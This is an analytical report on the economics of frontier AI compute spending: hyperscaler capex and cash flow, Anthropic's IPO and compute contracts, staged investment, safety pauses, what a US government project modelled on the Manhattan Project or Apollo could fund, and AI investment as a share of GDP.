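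Later results suggest the crossing came early in that range. Advisor Perspectives (2026) found that combined capex had begun to exceed operating cash flow by the second quarter. On Epoch AI's trend, Alphabet would cross in early 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. But Alphabet has already had its first quarter of negative free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capex) as a public company, according to Orion, an investment firm. Amazon's twelve-month free cash flow has also turned negative, while Microsoft's remains positive.

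All five companies make large profits because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, but they spend the cash at the start. If the trends continue, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by 1.70/1.23, or 1.38×, each year. One year after capex overtakes cash flow, the companies would need savings or outside money for 28% of their capex, and after two years for 48%.

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts the five companies' capex at $755 billion in 2026, based on forecasts, and $1.09 trillion in 2027, based on its own estimate. If about a quarter of the 2027 figure had to come from savings or outside money, that would be roughly $270 billion, more than twice what Anthropic raised in the largest share offering in history. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares and that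 Amazon has sold bonds. A hyperscaler with a long record of profit can probably borrow or sell shares on this scale for a few years, but it now has to persuade investors or lenders that the spending is worthwhile, which it did not have to do in 2024.

### The case for spending trillions

The strongest reason to spend far more on AI than it earns today is the potential to automate work for which people worldwide are paid roughly $60 trillion a year. GATE, an economic model of AI investment that Epoch AI released in 2025, puts the optimal immediate investment in AI at $25 trillion, or about five months of that pay. Epoch AI itself calls the result dubious, and the five hyperscalers' entire capex for 2026 is only about 3% of that amount.

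An invented example shows why an investor might accept the argument and still refuse to pay. Suppose AI takes over 5% of the world's paid work, worth $3 trillion a year, and AI companies keep a third of this as profit before paying for chips. If a generation of chips earns money for three years, the total return is $3 trillion, and an investment of $1 trillion breaks even on average if the chance of success is one in three. But a company that invests the $1 trillion alone and wins a quarter of the market gets back only $750 billion. It loses money even if AI succeeds, so it should invest that much only if it expects to keep rivals out.

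Competition also pushes developers to spend early. At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that a developer with too little capacity could lose its customers to competitors, according to EconoTimes. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, found that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its own research. A developer that believes it could lose its whole business by falling behind will spend more than the expected profit from its next model alone would justify.

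Wachter and Wachter, a finance professor and an investment researcher, reason in the other direction and work out what companies must expect from what they spend. In their model, a company adds capital until the return on the last dollar just covers the required return and the wear on the equipment. The best amount of capital is proportional to productivity:

capital after / capital before = productivity after / productivity before × adjustment for the chance of further jumps

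They found that the 2027 capex estimate makes sense only if AI multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. That jump alone would add about 5 percentage points to US GDP by 2030. If they allow a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years, the gain ranges from 5 to 58 percentage points. They also cite a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity across the economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

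This result measures the optimism of the companies building data centres and is not evidence that the returns will arrive. It assumes that every company invests only what its expected profits justify. If fear of rivals drives part of the spending, companies expect less than the model implies. The 50% chance is also an assumption, chosen by the researchers to represent the greatest possible uncertainty. The model also leaves out any difficulty in raising money. An investor who cited the 2.7 as a reason to fund more data centres would be arguing in a circle, because the figure is inferred from what companies already spend.

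### The case for spending in steps

Because developers order capacity so far ahead of demand, they face a dilemma that Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes: too much capacity eats into profits, and too little sends customers elsewhere. The standard solution for a seller in this position is to keep buying until

chance of using the next unit = cost of the unit / revenue from the unit

Anthropic earned $1.72 for each dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. If used capacity earned that much and idle capacity earned nothing, it should buy more as long as the chance of using the extra capacity is above 1/1.72, or 58%. The best amount to buy would then equal its 42nd-percentile forecast of demand. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said the company plans around a more cautious scenario, near the 10th percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. Failing to pay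 those bills could bankrupt a developer, which is worse than losing some profit on missed sales.

That caution was expensive in 2026, when demand exceeded the forecast and Anthropic had to buy capacity at short notice. The caution also shows that willingness to pay can be well below what the average forecast would support.

Chips lose value quickly, which makes early purchases riskier. At the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues assume, a chip is worth about a fifth of its original price after a five-year lease. The racks secure Anthropic's TPU debt, so the lenders' collateral loses value while the loan is outstanding. But in 2026, shortages pushed up the hourly price of AI chips by about 30%, at least for a while. Lenders take a large risk if they count on such a shortage lasting for the whole loan.

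Epoch AI described how investors would respond to this uncertainty when OpenAI was spending about $13 billion a year on compute. It expected them to pay for a tenfold expansion, wait for the new models to reach customers, look at the returns and then decide about the next tenfold. The trouble is that each step takes longer than the last:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Time from plan to use |
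|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in cluster cost adds about a year to the lead time. A funder that waits for results before each tenfold step can increase its spending by at most a factor of 10^(1/*L*) a year, where *L* is the lead time in years. The limit is 3.2× with a lead time of two years, 2.2× with three years and 1.7× with four and a half years. Cluster costs have grown about 2.5× a year, so a funder that waits falls behind once lead times pass two and a half years. By Epoch AI's estimates, lead times reach that length when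 clusters cost $10–30 billion, which is roughly what the largest ones cost now.

Epoch AI applied its estimate to OpenAI, which then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace OpenAI would own $1 trillion worth around 2030. Longer lead times would delay this until about 2035, because the delays accumulate from one step to the next. The forecast covers a developer's total compute, and Epoch AI thought the largest training runs could keep growing 5× a year for another year or two if developers gave them a larger share of it.

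The slowdown had not appeared in spending by late 2026. Anthropic's compute spending was growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, both faster than the 2.2× that Epoch AI had started from. Developers avoided the delay by reserving capacity before they had results. Anthropic has already reserved capacity for 2028 to 2031, and Business Today reports that half of its $901 billion consists of leases that have not started. Epoch AI also noted that lead times can be shorter than its table suggests. xAI built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, which would normally take one to two years.

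Some of the new contracts still let a developer proceed in steps. Anthropic can cancel most of the computing it rents from Musk's company with 90 days' notice, and the lenders for its TPU systems pay only as the racks arrive. A right to cancel lets a developer reserve capacity now and decide later, when it knows more about demand. The supplier bears the risk until then, and will presumably charge for it or stop offering such terms if customers become scarce. Based on Radar Digital's figures, about three-quarters of Anthropic's commitments don't include a right to cancel.

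### Whether revenue persuades backers

Epoch AI's 2024 study of the limits to scaling suggested that backers would probably keep paying for larger runs if a new model earned $20 billion in its first year. Anthropic as a whole has passed this mark, with revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after it released Opus 4.5 in late 2025. That is $28.6 billion more than its revenue for all of 2025. But Anthropic released several models during those months and does not report revenue for each, so nobody outside the company can say whether any single model earned $20 billion.

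Once the revenue came in, backers behaved much as Epoch AI predicted. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and almost $118 billion in November. But lenders had already financed its chips when its yearly revenue was less than $10 billion. They relied on guarantees from Broadcom and Google and on the growth of Anthropic's sales, and did not wait for one successful model. Revenue of $20 billion was apparently enough to attract far more money, but Anthropic did not need it to raise the first tens of billions.

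Investors did not pay for a training run of that size, though. The highest cost estimate for any known run is still $1 billion. Most of the new capital goes into capacity that developers can use to serve customers, run experiments or do final training runs. Lenders would probably be much warier of a loan whose repayment depended on the success of one model. In early 2024 Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief.

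The Nasdaq fell more than 11% between early October 2026 and Anthropic's first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). US share indexes reached their lowest level in seven months that day, Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Analysts blamed the declines on worries about how AI companies would finance their spending and whether it would pay off. Anthropic still sold more shares than it had planned, at a price above its target range of $70 to $78, and the shares rose 17% on the first day.

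The fall did make the money more expensive. Press reports had valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion before it began presenting its offer to investors, but it sold shares at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. At the higher valuation, existing owners would have given up about 6% of the company for the same $118 billion, instead of 8%. A developer that investors want can accept that difference, but after a 90% fall, raising the same sum would mean selling most of the company.

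Weaker companies have more trouble raising money. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital was an early investor in Anthropic, recommended Anthropic's shares but said his firm had reduced its investments in AI infrastructure. If other investors do the same, developers will raise money easily while the companies that build their data centres struggle to raise it. The shortage of funding would still affect developers through higher rents or late deliveries. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, but it raised $11 billion privately in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, Nairametrics reports.

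### Pauses for safety

A developer may also spend less than it could because it considers a larger model too dangerous to train. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that companies must improve AI models more slowly. After the share sale he promised that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as a weaker commitment, concluding that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

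Shareholders would have little power to prevent a pause. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), Amodei and his six co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The compute contracts put more pressure on Anthropic, which owes an average of $5.9 billion a month in the year to September 2027, whether it trains models or not.

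The cost of a pause depends on demand at the time. If customers want more computing than Anthropic has, it can use its training chips to serve them and earn money during the pause, but if demand is weak, the chips sit idle and Anthropic still has to pay for them. A long pause is expensive in either case if rivals keep improving their models, so a developer would find it much easier to stop if its competitors stopped too. Courts could also impose a halt. EconoTimes reported in November 2026 that California nonprofits had sued developers to try to bar more capable systems.

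A short pause in spending growth can shift the date when spending reaches a ceiling by as much as a large error in the estimated ceiling. If the cost of the largest run normally grows 2.5× a year, holding it flat for six months delays that date by six months, as would raising the ceiling by 58%. If revenue keeps growing during the pause, the ceiling rises too and the delay is longer.

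## What a government could fund

The investors and lenders behind Anthropic and OpenAI need a return on their money. A government can fund a training run that never earns back its cost, and it can raise more money than any company by taxing and borrowing. Forecasters estimating the upper limit on spending have therefore looked at what the US government paid in the past to reach one clear technical goal. They usually choose the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon from 1969 to 1972. In both cases, the government feared that a rival power would reach the goal first.

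### The Manhattan Project and Apollo as shares of GDP

Forecasters use the Manhattan Project and Apollo as precedents but disagree on which took the larger share of GDP. Carey, who needed a government ceiling for his 2018 date calculation, put the Manhattan Project at about 1% of GDP and NASA at about 0.5% during Apollo. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the Manhattan Project at 0.4% and NASA at 0.8%.

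Estimates of the Manhattan Project's share of GDP differ mostly because they use different years. Carey took his 1% from a 2017 study that divided the project's three-year cost of $2 billion by 1945 GDP of $228 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) divides peak-year spending by that year's GDP and gets 0.4%, or about $0.9 billion.

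Spending records support the lower figure. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the project was spending $100 million a month by mid-1944. A year at that rate would have equaled 0.5% of 1944 GDP, using the GDP series in Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost*. The Congressional Research Service gives 1946 as the peak year, while Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives 1944. The project's total cost rose only from $1.89 billion at the end of 1945 to $2.2 billion at the end of 1946, so 1944 is much more likely. The choice of year hardly affects the percentage because GDP was almost the same in both.

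Apollo's share of GDP depends on whether all of NASA's spending is counted. Carey divided NASA's $4.5 billion for 1966 by GDP of $815 billion, which gives 0.55%. Apollo received $3.0 billion of that, or 0.4% of GDP. The *Aeronautics and Space Report of the President* lists higher figures for NASA's budget authority, the money Congress allows an agency to commit: $5.25 billion in fiscal year 1965 and $5.18 billion in 1966. The 1966 figure is 0.64% of GDP. Berg and Ho's 0.8% is harder to reproduce, since $5.25 billion would be 0.8% of GDP only if GDP were $656 billion. NASA's actual payments may have exceeded its new budget authority in some years, which could explain part of the gap.

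Carey therefore compared a multi-year total for one programme with a single year of the other. The table uses the same measure for both programmes, and converts their shares of GDP to today's money using the GDP of $30.5 trillion that Berg and Ho's figures imply.

| Programme | Peak year as share of that year's GDP | Whole cost as share of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 0.4% ($122 billion) | 0.9% ($270 billion) |
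| Apollo alone | 0.4% ($112 billion) | 2.4% ($730 billion) |
| All of NASA at Apollo's peak | 0.55–0.8% ($170–244 billion) | |

The two programmes took the same share of GDP in their peak years, but Apollo lasted much longer and cost almost three times as much in total as a share of GDP. A government's annual AI budget is better compared with the yearly share, and a cluster bought over several years with the total cost. One per cent of GDP is therefore too high as a yearly precedent for a single project, but reasonable as the price of a whole cluster. If costs grow 2.4× a year, they would reach a ceiling of 0.4% about a year earlier than a ceiling of 1%.

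Either programme would stand out more in today's federal budget. Nintil's *US Federal R&D spending decline* quotes the economists Jonathan Gruber and Simon Johnson, who say that total federal research and development spending peaked at nearly 2% of GDP in 1964 and fell to about 0.7% over the next fifty years. An AI project at NASA's 0.8% would more than double federal R&D spending from that level.

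### What $244 billion a year would buy

Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run a US government project could carry out if it took control of private companies' AI chips and received the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. They assumed political support and ample money, but did not predict that a government would start such a project.

They took the higher share, $244 billion a year for three years, and assumed that 80% of it buys hardware. In the first year a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the figure for Nvidia's H100, and each year it buys 1.3 times as much as the year before.

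| Year | Hardware spending | FLOP per second per dollar | Speed added (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $195 billion | 2.2 × 10¹⁰ | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| 2 | $195 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 5.6 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | $195 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| Total | $586 billion | | 1.7 × 10²² |

The whole cluster then runs for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Chips perform twice as many operations in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which adds a factor of two:

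1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

This is about 240 times the compute estimated for Grok 4. If the government spent only the Manhattan Project's share of GDP, the run would be half as large, a difference of about five months if compute grows fivefold a year. The run would use up roughly 9% of the cluster's value, or $50 billion, leaving the government with more than $500 billion of hardware.

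The price assumption looks cautious. It implies about $45,000 per H100, near the top of the range that Epoch AI gives for the chip and its share of servers and networking. By the end of 2025, each dollar spent on a whole cluster bought perhaps 4.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second, more than Berg and Ho assumed for their third year. At that price throughout, the same budget would buy a training run of about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming such a large order did not raise prices.

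In their other calculation, Berg and Ho multiplied Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute, allowed for depreciation, and valued the AI hardware already in the US at about $99 billion. They expected US buyers to add about $230 billion of hardware a year if the revenue trend continued. The total would be equivalent to 27 million H100s, which they estimated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days.

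That last step is difficult to reproduce. With the same 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65% utilisation. The lower result is still close to Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027.

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024), Epoch AI had judged that a run of the same size would likely be possible by 2030 without a national project. The government's head start depends mostly on when it begins. To complete the cluster by the end of 2027, it had to start spending in 2025. If it started in 2027, it would complete the cluster at the end of 2029, and two more years of cheaper chips would raise the run from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. By then, private developers might be about to train a model of that size.

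### Finding the electricity

Berg and Ho calculated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so at that efficiency the servers alone would need 34 gigawatts. Their estimate is lower because they assumed that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year and accounted for the 40% utilisation. It also includes 10% for cooling and power distribution.

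The result is probably too low. Chips at 40% utilisation draw well over 40% of their rated power, and Cottier and colleagues put the average draw at about 75%. If Berg and Ho multiplied rated power by 40%, as their inputs suggest, using 75% instead would raise the result to about 14 gigawatts. The budget also suggests a higher figure, since $732 billion would pay for about 19 gigawatts at Epoch AI's typical cost of $38 billion per gigawatt for an AI data centre.

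The difference matters because Berg and Ho found enough power in plants that companies had already planned. Developers expected to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027 that nobody had planned in 2021, which would cover 7.4 gigawatts but not 14. Building a plant of more than 3 gigawatts from scratch has historically taken about five years.

Unlike a company, the US government can use the Defense Production Act to move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue. Berg and Ho think it could also requisition power from existing plants near large data-centre sites in Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania. The generating equipment for 7.4 gigawatts would cost about $8 billion, around 1% of the three-year budget, so the government could pay far above the usual price to get it sooner.

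### New money and pooled chips

Much of the gain in this estimate would come from combining companies' chips, not from public money. If one organisation controlled the chips that several companies now own, and gave its largest run the same fraction of them as the companies do, that run would have 4 to 5 times the compute. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would bring larger runs forward by about a year, which is consistent with compute growing fivefold a year.

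New money would add less. Berg and Ho expected US buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware in any case, so another $244 billion would roughly double the total if chipmakers could fill the orders. Doubling compute is equivalent to about five months of growth. If chipmakers could not expand that quickly, the government would mostly buy chips that private companies would otherwise have received, which would have much the same effect as pooling.

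The rest of the gain comes from using every chip for one run. A two-year lead at fivefold annual growth means 25 times more compute. In the calculation from Nvidia's sales, which includes no additional public money, pooling supplies a factor of 4 to 5. Most of the remaining factor of 5 or 6 would have to come from diverting chips from serving customers and running experiments for 100 days. The estimate does not count the sales the chips' owners would lose.

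Pooling also becomes less valuable as the market concentrates. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25× a year while the leading company's share of it grows 1.5× a year. At those rates, the gain from pooling would fall from about 4.5× to 2× in two years, because the leading company would already control many of the chips a government would pool.

A government that relied on its own machines would start far behind. Companies own 80% of AI supercomputers, and the government share has declined, according to the reference site Longterm Wiki. With nuclear weapons, by contrast, the US government built and paid for the plants itself.

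### How well the comparison holds

Like a developer buying a cluster, the government spent most of the Manhattan Project's money on equipment that outlasted the first products. Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, calculated that 73% of the money went on plant rather than on operating it. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, took only 4%. Brookings divides the project's cost by the four bombs it produced and gets $5 billion each in 1996 dollars. This is like charging a whole cluster to one training run, since the plants could go on making material for more bombs.

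The Congressional Research Service points out that the government was the only intended customer for both the bomb and the Moon rocket, so neither had to sell. AI chips, by contrast, have many buyers, who can earn money from them immediately. A government would compete with companies that want as many chips as they can get. If purchase prices rose by 30%, as hourly rental prices did in 2026, the 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would shrink to about 9 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Berg and Ho acknowledge that they left out such price effects. A government with legal power over suppliers might instead push prices down, because Nvidia sells its chips for far more than they cost to make, but a lower price would not create more chips.

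The war gave the Manhattan Project a freedom to spend that would be hard to repeat. Roosevelt paid for the early research from discretionary funds, and officials turned away members of Congress who tried to investigate, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check". The original estimate of $148 million eventually grew to $2.2 billion. An AI project costing $244 billion a year could hardly stay secret, and Congress would have to vote for the money knowing roughly what it was for.

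Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might strengthen the case for a national project but also make it harder for Nvidia to supply the chips. The Manhattan Project depended much less on a factory that an enemy could blockade.

Apollo is the better guide to peacetime spending. Berg and Ho's calculation makes the full sum available in the first year, but NASA's budget authority took three years to grow from $964 million in fiscal year 1961 to $5.1 billion in 1964. It then stayed at about $5 billion a year until 1967, so there is a precedent for three years of peak spending. By fiscal year 1969, however, which ended weeks before the first Moon landing, it had fallen by about a quarter, which suggests that a government may become less willing to pay before it reaches its goal.

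The Congressional Research Service also studied the federal energy technology programme, which forecasters rarely mention. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge of Americans' lifetimes, apart from preventing war, but federal spending on energy technology peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. The programme had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to succeed in a commercial market, as AI models do. Forecasters who choose only the Manhattan Project and Apollo are choosing cases in which spending matched the rhetoric. Today 0.1% of US GDP would provide about $30 billion a year for AI. On Berg and Ho's assumptions, that would still pay for a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP after three years, roughly 30 times the size of Grok 4's.

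More money cannot shorten every step. Developers test each increase in scale with smaller runs before they commit to the large one, and these tests have to happen one after another. Berg and Ho think this may be partly why GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more work than OpenAI expected. The project Berg and Ho describe would have to increase compute by about three orders of magnitude in two and a half years.

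### What governments have funded

A national AI project has official supporters in Washington. Berg and Ho report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence its top recommendation in November 2024, and that the Department of Energy repeatedly compared AI to the Manhattan Project in 2025. In November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order for the Genesis Mission, which uses the department's supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The order also invoked the Manhattan Project, but only Congress can appropriate money.

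The large public programmes of 2022 to 2025 mostly paid for chip factories. The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over five years, or about 0.04% of GDP a year. In May 2024 China set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), or about 0.25% of one year's GDP, to be invested over several years. The European Commission came closer to funding training directly. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund, about 0.1% of the EU's yearly output, for "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, close to the number reported for GPT-6 Astra.

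Japan promised much more relative to its size. In November 2024 its government announced at least ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) in support for chips and AI by fiscal year 2030. Over seven years, that is more than 0.2% of GDP a year, about half the Manhattan Project's peak share. But the money also covers chip factories, and because Japan's economy is much smaller than that of the US, it comes to only about $9 billion a year. A training run costs roughly the same everywhere, so a share of GDP that would make the US government the world's largest spender would leave most countries far behind. At 0.4% of GDP, Japan could spend about $16 billion a year and China about $75 billion.

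None of these programmes comes close to $122 billion a year, but private plans do. When Trump announced the Stargate data-centre venture in January 2025, its backers, including SoftBank and OpenAI, said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. Anthropic's compute commitments alone average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030. A government that matched the Manhattan Project's peak share would therefore have a compute budget about the size of one leading developer's. To train a much larger model than the companies can, it would have to spend several times that share or take control of their chips.

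## Total AI investment as a share of GDP

The limits calculated so far each apply to a single payer. A top-down extrapolation instead continues the trend in total AI investment. In 2026, AI investment inside the United States is more than four times as large a share of GDP as Manhattan Project spending was in its peak year.

### What the totals include

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that worldwide capex on AI would approach $1 trillion a year during 2026, or almost 1% of world output. That is also about 3% of US GDP, though the spending includes investment outside the US. In August Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) used a different method and also arrived at $1 trillion, but placed only $581 billion of it in the US, or 1.8% of US GDP.

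Goldman's economists began with the capex of the US hyperscalers, which analysts expected to reach $794 billion. They subtracted these companies' 2022 spending, because nearly all the growth since then has gone to AI. They then added listed companies in the US and abroad, and private companies whose spending the press had reported. They concluded that the usual hyperscaler figure understates world AI investment by about $200 billion and overstates US AI investment by about the same amount. Two cross-checks, one based on the profits of companies that gain from the boom and one on official investment and trade data, gave similar totals. Goldman warns that some of its assumptions are hard to verify and that it may have counted some leased equipment twice.

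*The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis, gives a much lower estimate of about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The estimate is based mainly on US national statistics and adds up US spending on computers above the 2015–2022 trend, data-centre construction and networking equipment. It differs from Goldman's 1.8% partly because spending rose quickly after the first quarter and partly because the two estimates cover different spending.

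Company accounts give the most up-to-date figures. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), economists at the US Federal Reserve, note in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that company capex includes spending unrelated to AI and leaves out data centres that the companies lease instead of buying. Because leasing is growing, capex could understate AI investment more each year.

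| Estimate | Period | Amount | Share of GDP | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026, annualised | near $1 trillion | almost 1% of world, 3% of US | AI capex worldwide |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | $1 trillion | 0.9% of world | AI-related capex worldwide |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026 | $581 billion | 1.8% of US | The part inside the US |
| Fitzgerald | 2026 | $720–740 billion | about 2.3% of US (arithmetic) | All capex of four companies, anywhere |
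| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | about $250 billion a year (arithmetic) | 0.8% of US | Computers, buildings and networks inside the US |

None of these shares measures how much AI adds to US output, because much of the equipment is imported and the national accounts subtract imports from GDP. Soto and colleagues found that in quarters when imports of computers and parts rose sharply, those imports offset much of the investment. Imports do not affect a spending ceiling, however, because the buyer has to pay for a chip wherever it was made.

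### How fast the total is growing

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* projected that capex at five hyperscalers would reach $770 billion in 2026 if it kept growing 70% a year, but noted that company statements and analysts pointed to somewhat slower growth. First-quarter spending was close to the trend, at $156.1 billion compared with the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had projected in February, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

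Spending then rose above the trend. Growth of 70% a year from the first-quarter figure would have taken the five companies to about $204 billion in the third quarter. Fitzgerald found that four of them, excluding Oracle, spent more than $210 billion, up 84% from a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure of $207 billion, up 83% from $113 billion a year earlier.

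The forecasts for 2027 are higher still but imply slower growth. Fitzgerald considers $1 trillion likely for the four companies, about 37% more than in 2026. Bank of America's estimate for the hyperscalers goes up to $1.16 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. Outside this group, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

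Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 0.9% of world output in 2026 to 1.3% in 2027 and 1.4% in 2028. In 2028, investment would grow only modestly faster than the world economy. But recent forecasts of this kind have been too low. In January the four companies planned to spend a little over $640 billion in 2026, and by October they had raised that total by about $90 billion. Goldman's own stock analysts think the consensus forecast for 2027 is probably too low.

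Investors may be less patient than the forecasters. The four companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard, and Google, Meta and Amazon all spent more cash than they took in.

### Earlier investment booms

The peak GDP shares of earlier investment booms offer one way to estimate a limit on AI investment. Goldman Sachs estimates that investment in earlier general-purpose technologies (those that spread through most of the economy, such as railways) peaked at 2–5% of GDP. *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* (Slok, 2026) gives figures for individual booms. In a Financial Times analysis, Nangle put AI investment at about 1% of US GDP, roughly half the share of the 1990s dot-com boom and similar to that of the US shale boom of the mid-2010s.

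| Boom | Share of US GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms and fibre, 2000 | 1.2% | Slok |
| Dot-com boom, 1990s | about 2% (arithmetic) | Nangle |
| Earlier general-purpose technologies, at their peaks | 2–5% | Goldman Sachs |
| Housing, 2005 | 6.6% | Slok |
| AI investment inside the US, 2026 | 1.8% | Goldman Sachs |
| All hyperscaler capex, 2025 | 1.4% | Slok |
| All hyperscaler capex, 2027–2029, analysts' forecast | about 3% | Slok |

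The dot-com figure is higher than the telecoms figure, probably because it covers more than telephone and fibre networks. Slok's 3% for the hyperscalers is also not directly comparable with the telecoms figure, because it includes data centres outside the US and spending unrelated to AI. Goldman's 1.8% is more comparable, and by that measure AI investment has already passed the telecoms peak.

AI investment has also generally climbed faster than investment did in the four earlier booms charted by Vanguard, the investment company. Three to four years into the AI boom, it had risen by about 1.1 percentage points of GDP. When investment rises quickly, investors have less time to learn whether the equipment is profitable before they have to pay for the next round.

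If the historical range were a ceiling, the trend would reach it soon. If AI investment inside the US keeps growing 70% a year while nominal GDP grows 5%, its share of GDP would rise by a factor of 1.62 each year, from 1.8% in 2026 to 2.9% in 2027, 4.7% in 2028 and 7.6% in 2029. It would pass the top of Goldman's range shortly after 2028 and the housing peak in 2029.

But a past peak shows only where investors stopped, and they may have stopped well short of what they could afford. Telecoms spending collapsed after reaching 1.2% of GDP, yet the same economy put more than five times that share into housing a few years later. Housing is a generous precedent for AI, because a house lasts for decades and a bank will lend against it for most of that time. AI chips lose about a third of their value each year, so their owners have to keep spending heavily just to maintain what they have. The historical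 range is best read as a warning that growth of 70% a year would take AI investment above every share in the table by about 2029, unless faster economic growth, perhaps from AI itself, kept the share lower.

### The frontier developers' share of the world's compute

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's total as long as the developer can keep increasing its share. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, but new chips take time to install. About 16 million were running by then if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI later estimated how many H100 equivalents the five best-equipped frontier developers used.

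| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval | Share of 16 million (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
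| All five | 6.13 million | | 38% |

On these figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 18% of the AI compute that was running, within Epoch AI's range of 15–20%. If 12 million chips were running, their share would be 24%. The rest of the world's AI compute serves smaller language-model developers, models that anyone can download and run, and systems largely unrelated to language models, such as those that choose which posts and advertisements people see. Five hyperscalers own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, and they rent much of it out.

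A developer cannot freely take over the remaining compute because customers have reserved much of it under long contracts, though it can sometimes buy those customers out. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using at the end of 2025, but the deal added no chips to the world's total.

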